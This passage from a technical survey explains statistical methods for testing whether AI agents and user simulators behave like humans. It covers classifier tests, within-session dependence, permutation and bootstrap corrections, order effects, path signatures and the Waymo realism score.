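where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions. Mehri and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 5,000 real and 5,000 simulated conversations for each simulator and task, with a fifth of the data held out. It was right between 90.9% and 99.6% of the time. Even the lowest figure implies a total variation distance of about 0.82 or more. GPT-5.4, whose coding divergence was one of the smallest, was recognisable 94.7% of the time, because the classifier can use differences within a cluster that the cluster shares do not show.

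Holding out data for testing reduces power when samples are small. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) points out that only part of the data enters the test statistic and that accuracy can take only a limited number of values. Suppose the firm trains the classifier on 20 people and 20 agent runs and tests it on another 20 of each. If the classifier labels half of these 40 sessions as agent runs, the number of correct labels must be even. Shuffling the test labels gives a p-value of 0.056 for 26 correct labels and 0.013 for 28, so the classifier has to label 70% of the sessions correctly to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

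If an agent's mean is 0.8 standard deviations above the human mean, the best cut-off between the two distributions classifies 65.5% of sessions correctly. The classifier test would therefore detect the difference less than half the time, compared with about 94% for a t-test on all 80 sessions. The classifier is worth using despite its lower power when the analyst has many sessions and little idea of where the difference lies.

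An older version of the classifier test trains the classifier on all the data, uses it to score every session, and compares the human and agent scores with a one-dimensional test such as Kolmogorov-Smirnov. This avoids setting data aside for testing, but the classifier scores the same sessions it was trained on, so a flexible one will separate the two samples even if both come from the same distribution. To get a valid p-value, the analyst has to shuffle the labels repeatedly and retrain the classifier each time.

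When the samples are unequal, a classifier can be accurate without telling the groups apart. With 40 people and 1,000 agent runs, one that always answers "agent" is right 96% of the time. Choudhary and colleagues tried classifying by single features, and with one of these they found every agent only by labelling every person and bot as an agent too. *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing* (2019) recommends adjusting the classifier's cut-off so that errors on the smaller group count equally. The test stays valid if the adjustment uses only the training data.

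### Features chosen or trained on the test data

If an analyst looks at 20 features, picks the one that best separates the agent from humans and tests it on the same sessions, the p-value does not account for the search. The analyst can correct for all 20 features, or choose one using half of the sessions and test it on the other half. A pilot study can also be used to choose the feature. All sessions by one person should go in the same half, or a classifier trained on one half may learn to recognise individuals.

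The search by Choudhary and colleagues shows how easy it is to choose features and test them on the same data. They trained each classifier on separate data, but used the held-out sessions both to compare feature sets and to report scores. The best of 6,188 five-feature sets had an average F1 of 0.991 over people, bots and agents, and some of that is probably luck, because it was the highest of so many scores. A different kind of classifier reached 0.97 with the same five features. The separation of agents from people was so complete that selection can hardly explain it.

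A developer can also train an agent to match the human distribution of a feature, such as pauses. A later test on pauses then shows that the training worked, but gives little reason to expect the agent's other behaviour to match. Overlapping data cause a similar problem. UserLM-8b was trained on WildChat, the source of the real conversations in its evaluation, so Mehri and colleagues advise caution about its results.

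A feature learned from data can be a poor measure of the behaviour it stands for, as Guo and colleagues' work on robot hands shows. They built their agents' movements from short segments learned from human demonstrations, then compared the agents' action sequences with human ones. On the hammering task, two of these agents scored 0.91 and 0.92, close to the human value of 1, but had a success rate of zero. The scores also depend on only two or three human trajectories per task, because each task had 25 demonstrations and a tenth of them were for testing.

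Guo and colleagues then used a measure that the agents had not been trained on. Nineteen judges watched pairs of videos, one of a person and one of an agent, and chose the one they thought was human. They picked the best agent 39% of the time, against 24% for the same learning algorithm without the human segments. A perfect imitation would be picked 50% of the time. The 39% comes from about 76 choices, and judges who were only guessing would deviate from 50% by at least that much about one time in twelve. The study is therefore too small to show whether the judges could still tell the best agent from a person.

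## Why the steps of a trajectory are not independent observations

Behavioural studies usually record many steps per person. In the web-form example, a test that treats all 8,000 pauses on each side as independent observations would reject true null hypotheses far more often than its nominal rate, because the pauses within a session depend on each other.

### Neighbouring steps and shared habits

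Neighbouring steps resemble each other because circumstances carry over from one to the next. Someone copying details from a passport will probably pause before several fields in a row. This effect weakens as steps get further apart, so it hardly links a pause at the start of the form with one at the end. Habits make even distant steps resemble each other. A slow typist, for example, tends to make long pauses from the first field to the last.

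Both kinds of dependence make an average less precise. With n independent observations, the variance of the average is the variance of a single observation divided by n. Suppose that neighbouring steps have a correlation of φ, and that steps k apart have a correlation of φᵏ. In a long session, the variance of the average is then larger by a factor of about

$$\frac{1+\varphi}{1-\varphi}$$

which is 3 for φ = 0.5, however long the session lasts. If shared habits instead give any two of the m steps in a session a correlation of ρ, the factor is

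$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

and it grows with the length of the session. Dividing the number of observations by the factor gives the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would determine the average equally well.

The same reasoning applies to the empirical distribution function, because its value at x is also an average, with each observation counted as 1 if it is at most x and 0 otherwise. When observations depend on each other, both curves tend to be further from the true one by chance, so D tends to be larger even if the agent behaves exactly like people. The standard threshold does not adjust for this, because it depends only on the number of observations.

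### Forty sessions of 200 pauses

For 8,000 independent pauses on each side, the threshold for D would be 0.0215. If two pauses in the same session have a correlation of 0.2, the inflation factor is 1 + 199 × 0.2 = 40.8. The 8,000 pauses are then equivalent to about 196 independent ones, and the threshold rises to about 0.137.

Recording longer sessions hardly helps:

| Pauses per session | Pauses per side | Effective sample size | Threshold if pauses were independent | Threshold for the effective sample size |
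|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1,000 | 172 | 0.061 | 0.146 |
| 200 | 8,000 | 196 | 0.0215 | 0.137 |
| 1,000 | 40,000 | 199 | 0.0096 | 0.136 |

With 40 people and a correlation of 0.2, the effective sample size cannot exceed 40/0.2 = 200. To learn more about people in general, the firm has to recruit more of them.

The corrected threshold of 0.137 is an approximation. D depends on the correlation between the zeros and ones that record whether each pause falls below a given value, rather than on the correlation between the pauses themselves. If the logarithms of the pauses are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.2, the zeros and ones have a correlation of 0.13 at the median and less in the tails. The formula also assumes that the gap between the curves varies along its length as it does for independent data, but a few extra slow typists in one sample shift its whole curve in the same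 direction. If people differ only in their average log pause, the correct threshold is about 0.085. With the uncorrected threshold of 0.0215, the test would still reject a true null hypothesis more than two thirds of the time.

A single effective sample size cannot give the correct p-value for every value of D, because the correction needed for correlation changes with the significance level. In *Quantitative Analysis of LISA Pathfinder Test Mass Noise*, Ferraioli, Congedo and colleagues (2011) simulated correlated measurements from a space mission and compared them with a theoretical curve. To get the correct threshold, they had to multiply the number of observations by 0.65 at the 32% level, 0.55 at the 5% level and 0.52 at the 1% level.

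### The effect on the energy distance

Two pauses from the same session tend to be closer in length than pauses from different people, which lowers the average distance within each sample. The average distance between the samples does not fall, because no human pause shares a session with an agent pause. The energy distance therefore rises even when the null hypothesis is true.

If two samples of 8,000 independent pauses come from the same distribution, and the log pauses are normal with a standard deviation of 1, the energy distance between the samples' log pauses averages 0.00028, counting self-pairs. If the log pauses instead have a correlation of 0.2 within sessions of 200, the average is 0.0062, 22 times as much. Shuffling the labels of individual pauses breaks up the sessions, so the shuffled values stay close to 0.00028, and the actual value looks far too large to be due to chance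 even though the distributions are the same.

Chwialkowski, Sejdinovic and Gretton (2014), in *A Wild Bootstrap for Degenerate Kernel Tests*, measured the resulting error rate for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Some of their samples came from a Gibbs sampler, an algorithm that draws from a distribution by changing one variable at a time, so that each draw resembles the one before. All samples had 500 observations and the same distribution. At a nominal 5% level, the ordinary permutation test wrongly rejected 4.0% of the time when both samples were independent draws, 52.8% when one came from the Gibbs sampler, and 68.0% when both did. The sampler's settings imply a correlation of 0.875 between successive values of each variable, which gives an inflation factor of 15. The 500 draws therefore estimated the averages about as precisely as 33 independent draws would have.

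The test did even worse on artificial sounds whose waveform changed slowly from one period to the next, with each period counted as one observation. It rejected a true null hypothesis 97.0% of the time with samples of 300 and 200 periods. Collecting more data of the same kind did not help, as the rate was 99.5% with samples of 900 and 600.

These experiments used a Gaussian kernel, but the problem also affects the energy distance, which is twice the squared MMD with a different kernel. Shuffling the labels destroys the dependence with either kernel, and only the exact error rates would differ.

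One result seems to contradict this. When Ferraioli and colleagues compared two correlated samples, the simulated thresholds for D were almost the same as the standard ones. They attribute this to the equal correlation in both samples, but that can't be a general rule, since the permutation test's error rate was highest when both samples came from the Gibbs sampler. A likelier explanation is that both of Ferraioli and colleagues' samples covered the same frequencies, and typical values differed widely between frequencies. This made the two samples more alike than random draws would be, which may have offset the effect of the correlation.

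### A current case

Researchers still report p-values for pooled steps. Amiri and Eyers (2026), in *Industrial Kinematic Trajectory Model (IKTM)*, trained a model to generate vehicle movements at industrial sites such as ports and mines. They compared how much generated and real vehicles turned each second and found a D of 0.36 to 0.47 at four sites, with p-values far below 0.001. They warn that the steps within a trip are correlated, so the p-value is only "indicative", while D still measures how far apart the two distributions are.

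The difference is almost certainly real despite the flawed p-value. Even if each of the 100 generated trips and each real vehicle counted as one observation, the threshold for D would be no more than about 0.2 at any site. A smaller D, such as 0.05, would have been impossible to interpret without a better method.

Amiri and Eyers used such a method for their main measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence. To estimate its chance variation, they repeatedly drew 100 whole trips from the real data and compared them with the rest of that data. In 97.5% of these draws the divergence was at most 0.0049 bits, while the model's average was between 0.035 and 0.050 bits. They point out that drawing single steps would have understated the variation.

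### Comparing whole sessions

The simplest fix is to run the test on one number per session, such as the mean pause. The sessions must be independent of each other, but the steps within a session can depend on each other in any way. A test on mean pauses could still pass an agent that alternated between very short and very long pauses, unless the analyst also compared a measure of the spread within each session.

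The analyst can compute D or the energy distance from all 16,000 pauses and then shuffle the 80 session labels, keeping each session's 200 pauses together. The shuffled samples then have the same dependence within sessions as the real ones, and the false-positive rate is correct if whole sessions are exchangeable under the null hypothesis.

This can also give more power than a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on session means. Suppose that people's log pauses follow the normal model described above and that the agent's are all 0.3 standard deviations too long. The true gap is then 0.119 for the pooled pauses, which is above the correct threshold of about 0.085, but 0.26 for the session means, which is below the threshold of 0.304 for 40 observations a side.

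A permutation test should shuffle the largest group of observations that reflect the same habits. In the study of browsing agents by Wang and colleagues, each student did every task three times, so the independent unit was the student, not the session. A student's three sessions would have to be shuffled as a group, but three agent runs are not exchangeable with that group because no one person produced them. Using one session per student avoids this mismatch. Agent runs can also depend on each other, for example if the agent keeps a memory between runs.

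Shuffling sessions tests whether whole sessions have the same distribution, which is a stricter hypothesis than equal distributions of pauses. An agent that draws every pause independently from the pooled human distribution matches people's pauses overall, but it has no slow or fast runs, so its session means vary much less. With 40 sessions on each side, a comparison of the average pause would still reject only about 5% of the time. With 40 human sessions and 1,000 agent sessions, it would reject about 62% of the time, because most of the shuffled sessions come from the less variable agent. The sessions do differ in distribution, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the agent's average pause differs from people's. Using equal numbers of sessions largely prevents this mistake.

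### Single long recordings

Some studies have one long recording, such as a single expert driving for hours, instead of many sessions. The analyst then has no sessions to shuffle and has to estimate the effect of dependence from the sequence itself.

The block bootstrap cuts the sequence into blocks of neighbouring steps, draws blocks at random with replacement, and joins them into a new sequence of the original length. Steps within a block keep their dependence. Repeating this many times shows how much the empirical distribution function varies by chance.

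Chandy, Schifano and colleagues (2025), in *Nonparametric Block Bootstrap Kolmogorov-Smirnov Goodness-of-Fit Test*, developed a version for comparing one sequence with a family of theoretical distributions, such as all normal distributions. They simulated 10,000 sequences for each setting. When the null hypothesis was true and the data were normal, the test rejected at these rates, against a nominal 5%:

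| Steps in the sequence | Neighbour correlation 0 | 0.38 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.5% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 17.1% |
| 200 | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.9% | 17.3% |
| 400 | 5.6% | 4.9% | 5.9% | 14.2% |
| 800 | 4.8% | 4.8% | 6.2% | 12.2% |

The method works well for weak dependence, and Chandy and colleagues recommend at least 400 steps for moderate dependence. It fails in the last column partly because the blocks were short, from 5 steps for the shortest sequences to 10 for the longest. When neighbouring steps have a correlation of 0.92, steps ten apart still have a correlation of 0.45, so cutting the sequence into short blocks removes much of the dependence. Longer blocks preserve more of it but leave fewer blocks to draw from. An automatic rule for choosing the block length sometimes picked blocks longer than the whole sequence.

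Ignoring dependence can change whether a test rejects at the 5% level. On four years of daily stock returns, the block bootstrap gave a p-value of 0.061 for one candidate distribution, while two methods that ignore dependence gave 0.022 and 0.014.

Chandy and colleagues leave a two-sample version to future work. *Testing for differences between two distributions in the presence of serial correlation* (2021) addresses the two-sample problem in climate research for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test and for Kuiper's test, a similar test that adds the largest gap in each direction.

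For the energy distance and the MMD, Chwialkowski and colleagues propose the wild bootstrap, which leaves the observations in place and multiplies them by random weights. With n steps in each sample, the energy distance is the average over all i and j of

$$h_{ij} = |x_i-y_j| + |x_j-y_i| - |x_i-x_j| - |y_i-y_j|$$

The analyst generates a sequence of weights with mean 0 that changes slowly,

$$W_t = e^{-1/\ell}\,W_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-e^{-2/\ell}}\;\varepsilon_t$$

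where the ε are independent draws from a standard normal distribution and ℓ sets how long the weights stay similar. The average of W_i W_j h_ij is one simulated value under the null hypothesis. The positive and negative weights cancel any consistent difference between the samples, while neighbouring steps get similar weights and so keep their dependence. The 95th percentile of many such values is the test's threshold.

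With ℓ = 20, the best of three versions rejected a true null hypothesis 5.2% of the time when one sample came from the Gibbs sampler and 6.0% when both did. The other two versions rejected it between 10.0% and 11.0% of the time. On the sounds, where the samples had unequal sizes, the false-positive rate fell from 14.5% with the smallest samples to 11.4% with the largest, which is still more than twice the nominal rate but far below 97%. Power to detect a difference in the sounds' brightness rose from 60% to 99.5%.

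The guarantees hold only for large samples, and only if the dependence between steps fades quickly enough as the steps get further apart. For samples of unequal size, the proof also requires a bounded kernel. The energy distance's kernel is bounded only if the feature is bounded, for instance if the script cuts off every pause at one minute.

Thinning keeps only every kth step, so that those left are nearly independent. If the correlation between neighbouring pauses is 0.9, the analyst must keep only every 29th pause to bring the correlation between kept neighbours below 0.05, which leaves 7 of the 200 pauses in a session. Chwialkowski and colleagues call heavy thinning wasteful.

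Thinning also doesn't remove the dependence between steps that comes from a person's habits, since a slow typist's pauses are long however far apart the sampled steps are. Short blocks and slowly changing weights have the same weakness when an analyst joins the sessions of many people into one sequence. With a single person's recording, the habits are part of what the test compares, so the result applies only to that person, because resampling one person's steps cannot show how much people differ.

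### Matched tasks

The two samples can also depend on each other. Suppose the firm pairs each agent run with one of the 40 people and gives both the same flight to book. A complicated itinerary slows both the person and the agent, so their sessions resemble each other.

This kind of dependence makes the ordinary test reject too rarely. If the session means in a pair have a correlation of 0.5, the difference between the two sample averages has half the variance it would have for unrelated tasks. Shuffling all 80 labels ignores the pairs and simulates the larger variance. In a comparison of means at a nominal 5%, the false-positive rate falls to about 0.6%. If the agent's mean is 0.4 standard deviations too high, the power is about 40%.

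Paired shuffling solves the problem. For each pair, the analyst swaps the "human" and "agent" labels with probability one half, then recomputes the statistic. Each itinerary still appears once on each side. In the same example, this raises the power to about 72% and restores the false-positive rate to 5%. The test needs at least six pairs to reject at the 5% level, because the smallest possible p-value is again two divided by the number of relabellings, which for six pairs is 2/2⁶, or 0.031. If one person did several of the tasks, the analyst has to swap all of that person's pairs together.

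*Detecting Perspective Shifts in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bridgeford and Helm, 2026) uses paired shuffling with the energy distance to compare agents with themselves at different times. Each of the 99 agents is a language model that answers questions as a member of the US Congress, drawing on that politician's tweets up to a given date. In the harder simulations, two unpaired tests had almost no power, while the paired test had nearly as much power as a test that was given the hidden structure of the simulated data. One of the unpaired tests used the same numerical representation of the agents as the paired test, so most of its disadvantage probably came from the lack of pairing.

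Paired shuffling still requires the pairs to be independent. Bridgeford and Helm note that the politicians reply to each other and react to the same news. If one event changes what many of them write, the 99 agents provide less evidence than 99 independent ones. The firm would have the same problem if its website was slow on the day it ran all the agent sessions. Running people and agents alternately over the same period would spread such disturbances across both samples.

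Bridgeford and Helm's test also assumes that answers to separate questions are independent. They say the method would need extending for agents that remember a conversation or adapt to it.

### Learning, fatigue and changing phases

The block bootstrap and the wild bootstrap assume that the sequence is stationary, meaning that its probabilities stay the same throughout. Otherwise, a block from the first minute cannot substitute for one from the last.

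Human behaviour often changes during a recording, as people learn where the buttons are and later get tired. Patzelt (2014), in *Instability and Information*, studied people who balanced a virtual stick, and found that training changed their behaviour qualitatively and that the change depended on how the experiment rewarded them. A recording that runs through the training would mix different kinds of behaviour, and the mixture would depend on when the recording stopped.

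Tasks also have phases. Suppose everyone fills in familiar details in the first half of a form, where 80% of pauses are shorter than a second, and payment details in the second half, where only 40% are. If the pauses are otherwise independent, the share of short pauses in a session of 200 has a standard deviation of 0.032. A block bootstrap with 20 blocks of 10 might draw 13 blocks from the first half and 7 from the second, although every real session contains 10 from each. This extra variation between resamples raises the estimated standard deviation to about 0.055, so the test loses power.

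Resampling blocks from a single recording can also make the test reject too often. Suppose each person discovers a shortcut at some random moment and is faster from then on. One recording contains only one such moment, so resampling its blocks cannot capture how much the moment varies from person to person, and the estimated variation is too small.

Shuffling whole sessions remains valid in both cases because it makes no assumption about what happens within a session, but it does require the sessions to be comparable. If the firm recorded people from the first field to the last but stopped the agent halfway, the pooled pauses would differ only because they cover different phases. Comparing each phase separately avoids this and shows where a difference occurs.

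The people and the agent must also have comparable experience. People have had practice by their third attempt, but an agent without memory starts fresh on every run. A test that pools all three attempts could reject the null hypothesis because people improved, even if the agent behaved exactly like people on their first attempt. Comparing the agent's runs only with people's first attempts would remove the difference in practice.

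## Order, history and the agent's effect on its own situation

Shuffling whole sessions keeps the false-positive rate correct, but a test can only find differences that its statistic measures. A statistic computed from single steps ignores their order, and the same steps in a different order can be very different behaviour.

### Two buttons, used equally often

Suppose a task offers two buttons, A and B, at every step. People and the agent both press each button half the time, but people switch to the other button with probability 0.9 and the agent with probability 0.1. A person's record might begin ABABABBABA, and the agent's AAAAAAABBB.

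| Two consecutive presses | People | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| AB | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| BA | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| BB | 0.05 | 0.45 |

Repeated presses make up 10% of people's pairs and 90% of the agent's. The distributions of single presses are identical, so the true Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap and the true energy distance are both zero. If the analyst pools the presses and shuffles whole sessions, the test will reject about 5% of the time however many sessions there are.

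Human and agent sessions differ in their share of repeated pairs. In sessions of 200 presses, this share varies by only about 0.02 by chance, so the human and agent values would not overlap. Four sessions on each side would be enough to reject the hypothesis that both sets of values come from the same distribution.

The share of A presses in each session would also distinguish the agent from people, though less directly. Because the agent stays on one button for long stretches, this share has a standard deviation of 0.105 across its sessions, compared with 0.012 for people. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on 40 sessions a side would probably detect this difference. The analyst would then know that the share varies more across the agent's sessions than across people's, but would not know why.

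### How choices change later situations

In the two-button task, pressing A or B doesn't change what happens next, but on most websites and roads, an action changes the situation for the next one.

Suppose that each page of a 20-page application form links to a help section, and that nobody who follows the link returns to the form. On each page, a person follows the link with probability 0.01 and the agent with probability 0.05. By the end, 18% of people and 64% of agent runs have left the form (1 − 0.99²⁰ and 1 − 0.95²⁰). With 40 human sessions and 40 agent runs, the first page would produce about two agent visits to the help section and probably no human ones, too few for a test to detect a difference. After 20 pages there would be about 26 agent visits and 7 human ones, and a test would easily detect the difference.

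An agent's choices can also differ greatly from people's without affecting later situations. If a page has a "next" button at the top and another at the bottom, people might nearly always use the lower one and the agent the upper one. Both would still see the same pages in the same order.

Gonuguntla (2026), in *The Replay Gap*, measured how quickly a change of policy leads to new situations. Two language models of different sizes fixed bugs in real software by typing commands. Gonuguntla stopped each run after 30% or 70% of its steps, rebuilt the computer's state in a fresh copy, and let either the other model or the same model continue from there. When the smaller model took over from the larger one at the earlier point, its first command differed from the original in 77% of cases. The figure was 6% when the larger model continued its own run. After a swap, the continuation matched an average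 of 8% of the original run's remaining commands before the first difference, compared with 74% without a swap.

These figures count any difference in the text of a command, even one that has no effect, so they exaggerate how much the situations differed. Both models were also weak, solving at most 3% of the tasks. But the comparison with the same model shows that most of the divergence came from the swap. A recording of one agent's run is therefore a poor guide to the situations another agent would meet, and a recording of a person probably is too.

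### States, choices and whole trajectories

An analyst can compare the situations that people and the agent get into, the actions they choose after the same history, or their whole trajectories.

| Comparison | What a match shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| States visited | The agent gets into the same situations as often as people do | Different actions that lead to the same place |
| Actions after the same history | The agent chooses as people do in the situations compared | Behaviour in situations left out of the comparison |
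| Whole trajectories | The agent's choices and situations both match | Nothing in principle, but it needs the most data |

An identity that Fujikawa and colleagues use connects choices with whole trajectories. In terms of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for an agent with policy π_A and people with policy π_H,

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_A\,\|\,P_H) = E_{P_A}\sum_{t<T}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_A(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_H(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)$$

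The difference between trajectories is the sum of the differences between choices, averaged over the histories that the agent reaches. In the two-button task, every press after the first adds 0.8 ln 9, or about 1.76, to this sum, even though the distributions of single presses are identical.

The average has to use the agent's own histories. In the help-section example, the agent spends an average of 7.2 of its 20 steps in the help section, while people spend 1.8. If the agent behaves strangely only there, a comparison based on recorded human histories gives that behaviour a quarter of the weight it has when the agent runs by itself.

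If the agent's choices matched people's exactly after every history that people can reach, its trajectories would match too, because it would never leave those histories. Real agents match only approximately, and their errors can lead them into situations where they have no human behaviour to imitate. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes open-loop operation, in which a policy produces a fixed trajectory from one initial observation, from closed-loop operation, in which it receives a new observation at every step and reacts to it.

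Results from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge suggest how much this feedback can matter. Montali and colleagues controlled simulated cars with a model that predicts traffic from recordings. Replayed human driving gets a realism score of 0.722. The model scored 0.575 when it replanned twice a second, but 0.338 when it replanned ten times a second and so relied on its own earlier output more often.

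### When state-action frequencies determine the policy

It would be convenient if the analyst only had to count how often each action occurs in each state. Let ρ(s, a) be the share of steps with state s and action a. If the policy depends only on the current state, which makes it a Markov policy, then

$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\rho(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\rho(s,a')}$$

for every state that occurs. If the environment's next state also depends only on the current state and action, and the analyst knows its rules, the policy determines the probability of every trajectory. Matching the state-action frequencies is then enough to match the whole behaviour distribution.

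This argument fails because people act on what they remember. In the two-button task the screen always looks the same, so there is only one state. The formula gives each button a probability of one half for both people and the agent, which describes neither policy. Adding the previous press to the state would recover the true switching probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. But people also remember an error message from ten pages ago, or a password they have already tried. Using the complete history as the state would include these memories, but almost every state would then occur only once.

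Differences between people cause the same problem even if nobody uses memory. Suppose half the people always press A and the other half always press B. Their pooled frequencies match those of an agent that tosses a coin at every step, although no person behaves like that.

*COGENT* (Chi, Davies and colleagues, 2026) tests a system of the same name that simulates a computer user by dividing a language model's work among modules for perception, memory and other mental processes. The researchers gave the system recordings of people's desktop sessions and had it predict each next action. When they removed its check on whether the previous action had worked, the share of exactly correct predictions fell from 57.3% to 53.6%, but the distance between its overall mix of actions and people's stayed at 0.056. Nearly half of the lost correct predictions were cases in which the person had stopped working,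 and the mix of actions doesn't include decisions to stop.

### Windows and transition counts

The simplest way to include order is to treat several consecutive steps as one observation. The cost in data grows quickly with the length of this window. Chi and colleagues sort desktop actions into eight classes, such as clicks, scrolling and text entry. For 40 sessions of 200 such actions, the numbers are:

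| Window length | Possible windows | Windows in the data | Average count per possible window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 64 | 7,960 | 124 |
| 3 | 512 | 7,920 | 15 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 7,840 | 0.24 |

Pairs need little data, and they are enough for the two-button task. The energy distance is 0 for single presses and 0.91 when each pair counts as one category. A two-step window misses any pattern that needs three steps, but five-step windows leave most categories empty. Neighbouring windows share steps, so the analyst still has to shuffle whole sessions.

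How often each action pair occurs matters, as well as which pairs occur. One measure in Fujikawa and colleagues' study is the Jaccard distance between the sets of action pairs in two trajectories, which is the share of pairs that appear in only one of them. In the two-button task, nearly every session of 200 presses contains AA, AB, BA and BB at least once, so the Jaccard distance between a person and the agent would usually be zero.

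A transition table records how often each action follows each other action, and dividing by row totals gives the probability of the next action. These probabilities help locate a difference, because if an agent differs from people only in what it does after scrolling, only the scrolling row changes. The pair counts can change in every row, because the agent's choices after scrolling also affect how often it performs the other actions. With eight action classes, there are 56 free probabilities to estimate, and those for what follows a rare action are the hardest. An action that makes up 1% of steps occurs only about 80 times in 8,000 steps, an average of ten for each action that could follow it.

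### Comparing actions after the same history

A conditional two-sample test checks whether people and the agent choose actions with the same probabilities after the same history, even if they reach those histories at different rates. Suppose that error pages account for 10% of people's steps and 40% of the agent's. Both press "back" 60% of the time on an error page and 5% of the time elsewhere. Overall, "back" makes up 10.5% of people's actions and 27% of the agent's. With enough data, a test on single steps would find a difference because the agent's earlier choices led it to more error pages, even though it reacts to them as people do.

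A conditional test can be simple when there are only a few clearly defined situations. For example, the analyst takes the first error page in each session, records the next action, and shuffles the human and agent labels among these observations. If only 15 of the 40 people ever see an error page, the test has only 15 human observations, and those people may have different histories before reaching the page. They may also be unusually careless, so the test could find a difference from typical agent runs that has nothing to do with error pages.

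Exact matching is impossible for histories such as cursor paths, because no two are identical. The analyst must assume that similar histories lead to similar choices and decide which histories count as similar. A strict rule leaves few observations to compare, but with a loose one the analyst can mistake the effects of different histories for a difference in how the agent and humans choose.

An agent, unlike a second person, can be given the exact recorded history of someone's session and asked for the next action. Chi and colleagues did this for 1,208 human actions in 100 desktop tasks. COGENT predicted 59.8% of the actions exactly, compared with 53.7% for an ordinary computer-using agent told to act like a user.

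Each history came with only one human action, so these are rates of agreement rather than comparisons of distributions. An agent can score higher on agreement by being more predictable than people are. In the two-button task, where people switch buttons 90% of the time, an agent that imitated them perfectly would match a person's next press 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), while one that always switched would match it 90% of the time.

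Competence also raises agreement, since an agent that picks an unworkable action can't match a person who picked a workable one. For 82 of the decisions, annotators had marked other actions that would also have worked. COGENT and a plain computer-using agent each chose a workable action 61.0% of the time. Of those workable actions, 32% of COGENT's matched the person's choice, compared with 18% of the plain agent's. That gap could be due to chance because there were so few decisions.

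Gonuguntla's method of restoring a session and continuing it many times would give a distribution of the agent's actions after one history. Doing the same for people is harder, because a second person who takes over the screen doesn't have the first person's memory of the session.

### Path signatures

A signature turns an entire path into a list of numbers that depend on the order of events. Its first level contains the total change in each coordinate. For a pair of coordinates i and j, the second level contains

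$$S_{ij}=\int_{0<s<t<1}dx_i(s)\,dx_j(t)$$

which adds up the movement in j, weighted by how much movement in i came before it. A cursor that goes one centimetre right and then one centimetre up has S = 1 for right before up and S = 0 for up before right. If it goes up first, the two values are reversed, while the first level stays the same. For button presses, the coordinates can be running counts of A and B. The second level then counts the pairs in which an A comes before a B, whether or not they are neighbours. This gives 4 for AABB and 3 for ABAB. Level m uses m integrals in the same way, so a path with d coordinates has dᵐ terms at that level.

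Chevyrev and Oberhauser (2018), in *Signature moments to characterize laws of stochastic processes*, used signatures to build a two-sample test for paths. They proved that the averages of all the signature's terms, rescaled to limit large ones, determine the distribution of a random path, except for its speed and any detour it retraces exactly. Adding time as a coordinate removes both exceptions, and is essential if pauses matter. *Signature-based validation of real-world economic scenarios* (2022) notes that the proof does not work for the log-signature, a more compact form of the signature.

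The test multiplies matching terms of two signatures and sums the products to get a kernel for the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It works on sessions of different lengths and with irregular time stamps. The true squared MMD can't be negative, unlike an energy distance based on dynamic time warping. With the rescaling and a time coordinate, it is zero only if the distributions are equal.

This generality requires a lot of data. In *Signature Maximum Mean Discrepancy Two-Sample Statistical Tests*, Alden, Horvath and Issa (2025) simulated two kinds of trendless random path, one of which fluctuated 1.5 times as much as the other. With 128 paths of each kind, the test missed the difference 72.6% of the time if it included comparisons of each path with itself, and 85.8% if it did not. A classical F-test comparing only the variances of the paths' end points would have missed it less than 1% of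 the time.

These misses occur because signature terms shrink quickly as the level m rises, roughly as 1/m!. The first level therefore dominates the statistic, and its average was the same for both kinds of path. Multiplying every path by 3 multiplies the terms at level m by 3ᵐ, which gives the higher levels more weight. This reduced the misses to 2.0% and 6.6%, so the choice of units affects the test even with only one feature.

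Alden and colleagues also tested paths with several features. These are the results for time and four features, without self-pairs. A test with no power would miss the difference 95% of the time.

| Paths on each side | Missed, original paths | Missed, paths multiplied by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 92.4% | 88.3% |
| 32 | 91.3% | 83.2% |
| 64 | 89.1% | 72.8% |
| 128 | 84.5% | 42.6% |
| 256 | 67.1% | 4.4% |

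With 40 sessions a side, a test like this would probably miss such a difference about nine times in ten without rescaling, and at least seven times in ten with it. The best multiplier also varies. In one experiment, values just above 1 helped, while another needed about 3.5. In a third, where the paths' final values had almost the same mean and variance but different skewness, multiplying did not help. The researchers cut the miss rate in that experiment from 94.6% to 28.8% by standardising the paths, adding a delayed copy of each one as a second coordinate, and applying another kernel first.

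An analyst has to make these choices on separate data. Alden and colleagues used 80% of their stock-market data for this purpose, and the same split would leave the firm with eight of its 40 sessions for the test. Transition probabilities or a few features that measure order directly suit a small study better. Signatures make more sense when there are hundreds of sessions and the analyst has little idea which patterns matter.

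### The Waymo realism score

The Waymo challenge gives a simulator about one second of recorded traffic and asks for 32 versions of the next eight seconds, in steps of a tenth of a second. Its score uses nine features:

- speed, acceleration, and their equivalents for turning
- distance to the nearest object, time to collision, and collisions
- distance to the road edge, and departures from the road

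For each vehicle and feature, the program puts the values from all 32 versions and all 80 time steps into one histogram, q. It then looks up the probability of the value x_t recorded at each step t in real traffic, and takes the geometric mean:

$$m=\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{T}q(x_t)\Big)^{1/T}$$

The total score is a weighted average over the nine features. In the original version, collisions and road departures have twice the weight of the others.

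The histogram discards the time of each value. Montali and colleagues chose this because they did not want to require a simulated driver to brake at exactly the same moment as the real one. But it also discards the order of the values. A car that accelerates for four seconds and then brakes equally hard for four has the same acceleration histogram as one that alternates between the two every tenth of a second. The two cars' speed histograms would differ, since speed builds up over time, so the nine features together recover some of the order.

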